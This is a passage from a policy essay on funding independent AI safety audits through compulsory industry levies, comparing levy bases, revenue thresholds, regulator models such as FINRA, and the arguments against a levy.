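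The EU's profit cap would also work badly for AI. OpenAI made a loss in 2025, so it would have paid nothing on that year's results, and a profitable company with a weaker model would have helped cover OpenAI's share.

### What should a levy be based on?

A levy of 0.1% on $20 billion in revenue, roughly OpenAI's annualized revenue by the end of 2025, would raise $20 million a year, twice the $10 million the AI Safety Fund started with. At 1.1%, the top rate of Britain's gambling levy, OpenAI would owe $220 million a year.

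These figures are slightly too high, because a yearly rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. A fast-growing company earns less than that over the calendar year, so a levy based on its 2025 accounts would have raised less than $20 million.

The choice of base for a levy can matter more than the rate. Suppose a government wants to raise $100 million a year from three developers. The first is a search company with $400 billion in revenue, $20 billion of it from AI. The second sells only AI and also has $20 billion in revenue. The third is a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a lot of investors' money. The search company and the AI-only company each account for 40% of the computing power the three use for training, and the start-up accounts for 20%.

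| Base of the levy | Search company pays | AI company pays | Start-up pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $95.2 million | $4.8 million | $0.02 million |
| AI revenue | $49.9 million | $49.9 million | $0.2 million |
| Computing used for training | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |

A levy on total revenue would be the easiest to check, since companies already report that figure to tax authorities, but it would charge a search company mostly for its advertising. A levy on AI revenue seems fairer. However, a company that adds a chatbot to an office suite can decide how much of the price to attribute to the chatbot, and would have good reason to attribute very little to it.

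Computing is closer to the source of the danger, and the start-up in the table may well be training a model as risky as its rivals'. But a levy on computing would take a fifth of the start-up's revenue. Computing is also an unstable measure, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it.

A levy based on what models can do would follow risk most closely. But evaluators would have to measure those capabilities, and they would face even more pressure if their findings set the bill than if those findings could only embarrass the developer. Developers would also owe less if their models did badly in tests. So capability is probably a better basis for deciding which models need an audit than for deciding how much a company owes.

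The FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose a different measure, investment in AI research and development. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to large investments of this kind spares start-ups. A drawback of basing a levy on research spending is that a developer would owe more if it hired 100 more safety researchers, unless the law excluded their salaries.

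### Who falls below the threshold

Any threshold for a compulsory levy excludes some companies, which can bias the audit results. Suppose 12 companies have frontier models, and six of them earn enough for the law to cover them. One of those six would fail an audit, as would three of the six smaller companies. The failure rate in the compulsory audits would be 17%, although the true rate for all 12 is 33%. Voluntary pools have the same kind of selection bias, but here legislators cause it by setting the threshold.

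This bias is easier to deal with than the voluntary kind, because outsiders know why a company is missing. A developer with $450 million in revenue is absent because of its size, not because it feared the result. Evaluators could test a few public models from companies just below the revenue threshold and compare them with models from companies just above it.

A $500 million revenue threshold can also change how companies behave. If the levy is 0.1% of total revenue, a developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million goes from owing nothing to owing $501,000. If the levy applied only to revenue above $500 million, the developer would owe $1,000, but it would still take on the full cost of a yearly audit when it crossed the threshold.

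New York first defined large developers by computing power and then switched to revenue, which narrowed the group, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is a poor guide to danger for some developers, because a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Smaller frontier developers in New York and Illinois still have to report serious incidents, but they don't pay the fee in either state, and those in Illinois don't need an audit. New York also exempts its universities when they do academic research.

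Open-weight developers may also escape, because a company that gives its model away earns little from it, however many people use it. This doesn't help developers that belong to a large group, because both states count affiliates' revenue. Alibaba, for example, would be far above $500 million.

Foreign developers are harder to reach. New York's law covers any model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so in principle it includes a Chinese model that New Yorkers download. But the state would struggle to collect from a company with no office, staff or bank account in America. It could charge the cloud companies that host the model for paying customers, but that would miss people who run it on their own computers. Chinese developers were absent from all seven of the voluntary arrangements, and an American levy might do little to change that.

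### A public fund or an industry regulator?

In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, drew on medicines regulation to propose that mandatory industry fees pay for an AI regulator. The regulator would have a large enough budget to hire outside evaluators itself. This would break the financial link between a developer and its evaluator, much as central payment did in Gujarat. It would also give the regulator power over evaluators, who might hesitate to report that an official had ignored a warning.

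Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has compared an industry-run body for AI to FINRA, which regulates brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but the law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Members pay fees that depend partly on their revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

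FINRA is a poor precedent for a purely voluntary body because a broker that dislikes its rules can't resign and carry on trading, which gives FINRA's examiners much of their power. Stan reports that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would operate without government oversight. Unless a law also made membership compulsory, a developer could leave after a harsh finding, and the Authority would resemble the early Responsible Care program more than FINRA.

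Even compulsory oversight leaves gaps in what a regulator may examine. FINRA inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage but had no authority over the investment-advice business through which he ran his fraud. FINRA's own 2009 review concluded that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. An AI regulator that could inspect only released models might likewise miss what a developer's AI agents do inside the company.

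Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, prefers competition to a single body. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for what happens in the real world. Competition could improve testing methods, since verifiers could win business with better tests. But if developers choose their verifiers, they may favour lenient ones. A government could keep the competition and remove the incentive to be lenient by letting verifiers compete for licences, then assigning licensed verifiers to developers by lot.

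### The case against a levy

#### It would burden new companies

A flat fee would burden start-ups most, as membership dues do. A percentage levy would avoid this, as would a threshold, though a threshold creates the gaps already described. Audits and paperwork would probably be a heavier burden than the levy itself, because they cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics object to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

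Some large developers support compulsory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law, according to Rewind 93.5, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* says OpenAI supports the audit clause of the FRONTIER Act but not the whole bill. A developer that already pays for outside evaluation has an honest reason to want its rivals to pay too. It would also benefit if the cost kept new rivals out, and its support for a law doesn't show which motive matters more.

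#### Companies would move

A company can't necessarily avoid a levy by moving its headquarters. New York's fee depends on whether a model is developed, deployed or operated in the state, so a developer that moved to Texas would still owe it unless it also stopped serving New Yorkers. Few companies would give up such a market to save 0.1% of revenue. A small country that charges a high rate faces a greater risk, because a developer might release its models there late or not at all.

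#### It would be too slow

A compulsory levy could take years to start. Britain took two decades to use its power to impose a gambling levy. Illinois's audits begin a year and a half after the governor signed the law, and California's register of auditors may not open until 2029. AI developers will have released many new models by then. Voluntary funding can also be slow. The AI Safety Fund called for proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners a year later. A government could set the levy in law and let an existing research funder spend it, which would avoid the delay of building a new agency.

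#### The companies would still have influence

Companies that have to pay can still bargain over what they get in return, as American drug companies do when Congress renews their fees. New York's audit clause was dropped before any developer had paid the state anything, so lobbying doesn't depend on a levy. But a levy could make lobbying worse if the regulator came to need the money and companies could threaten to oppose the levy's renewal. A fixed formula with no expiry date would give companies fewer occasions to negotiate, but it would also be harder to correct if legislators had chosen the wrong base for the levy.

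#### Voluntary cooperation might stop

A developer that must pay a $20 million levy may decide that it has done its share and cancel $8 million in voluntary grants. Safety research would then gain only $12 million. Letting companies deduct voluntary gifts from the levy would encourage them to keep giving, but it would also let each donor keep choosing what its money pays for.

Losing voluntary access would be worse than losing the gifts. No state law would entitle METR to the access it has at Anthropic. If Anthropic replaced that arrangement with the minimum Illinois requires, an auditor reading documents on the premises might not be allowed to take notes. A levy raises only money, so legislators could reduce this risk by also writing a strong right of access into the law.
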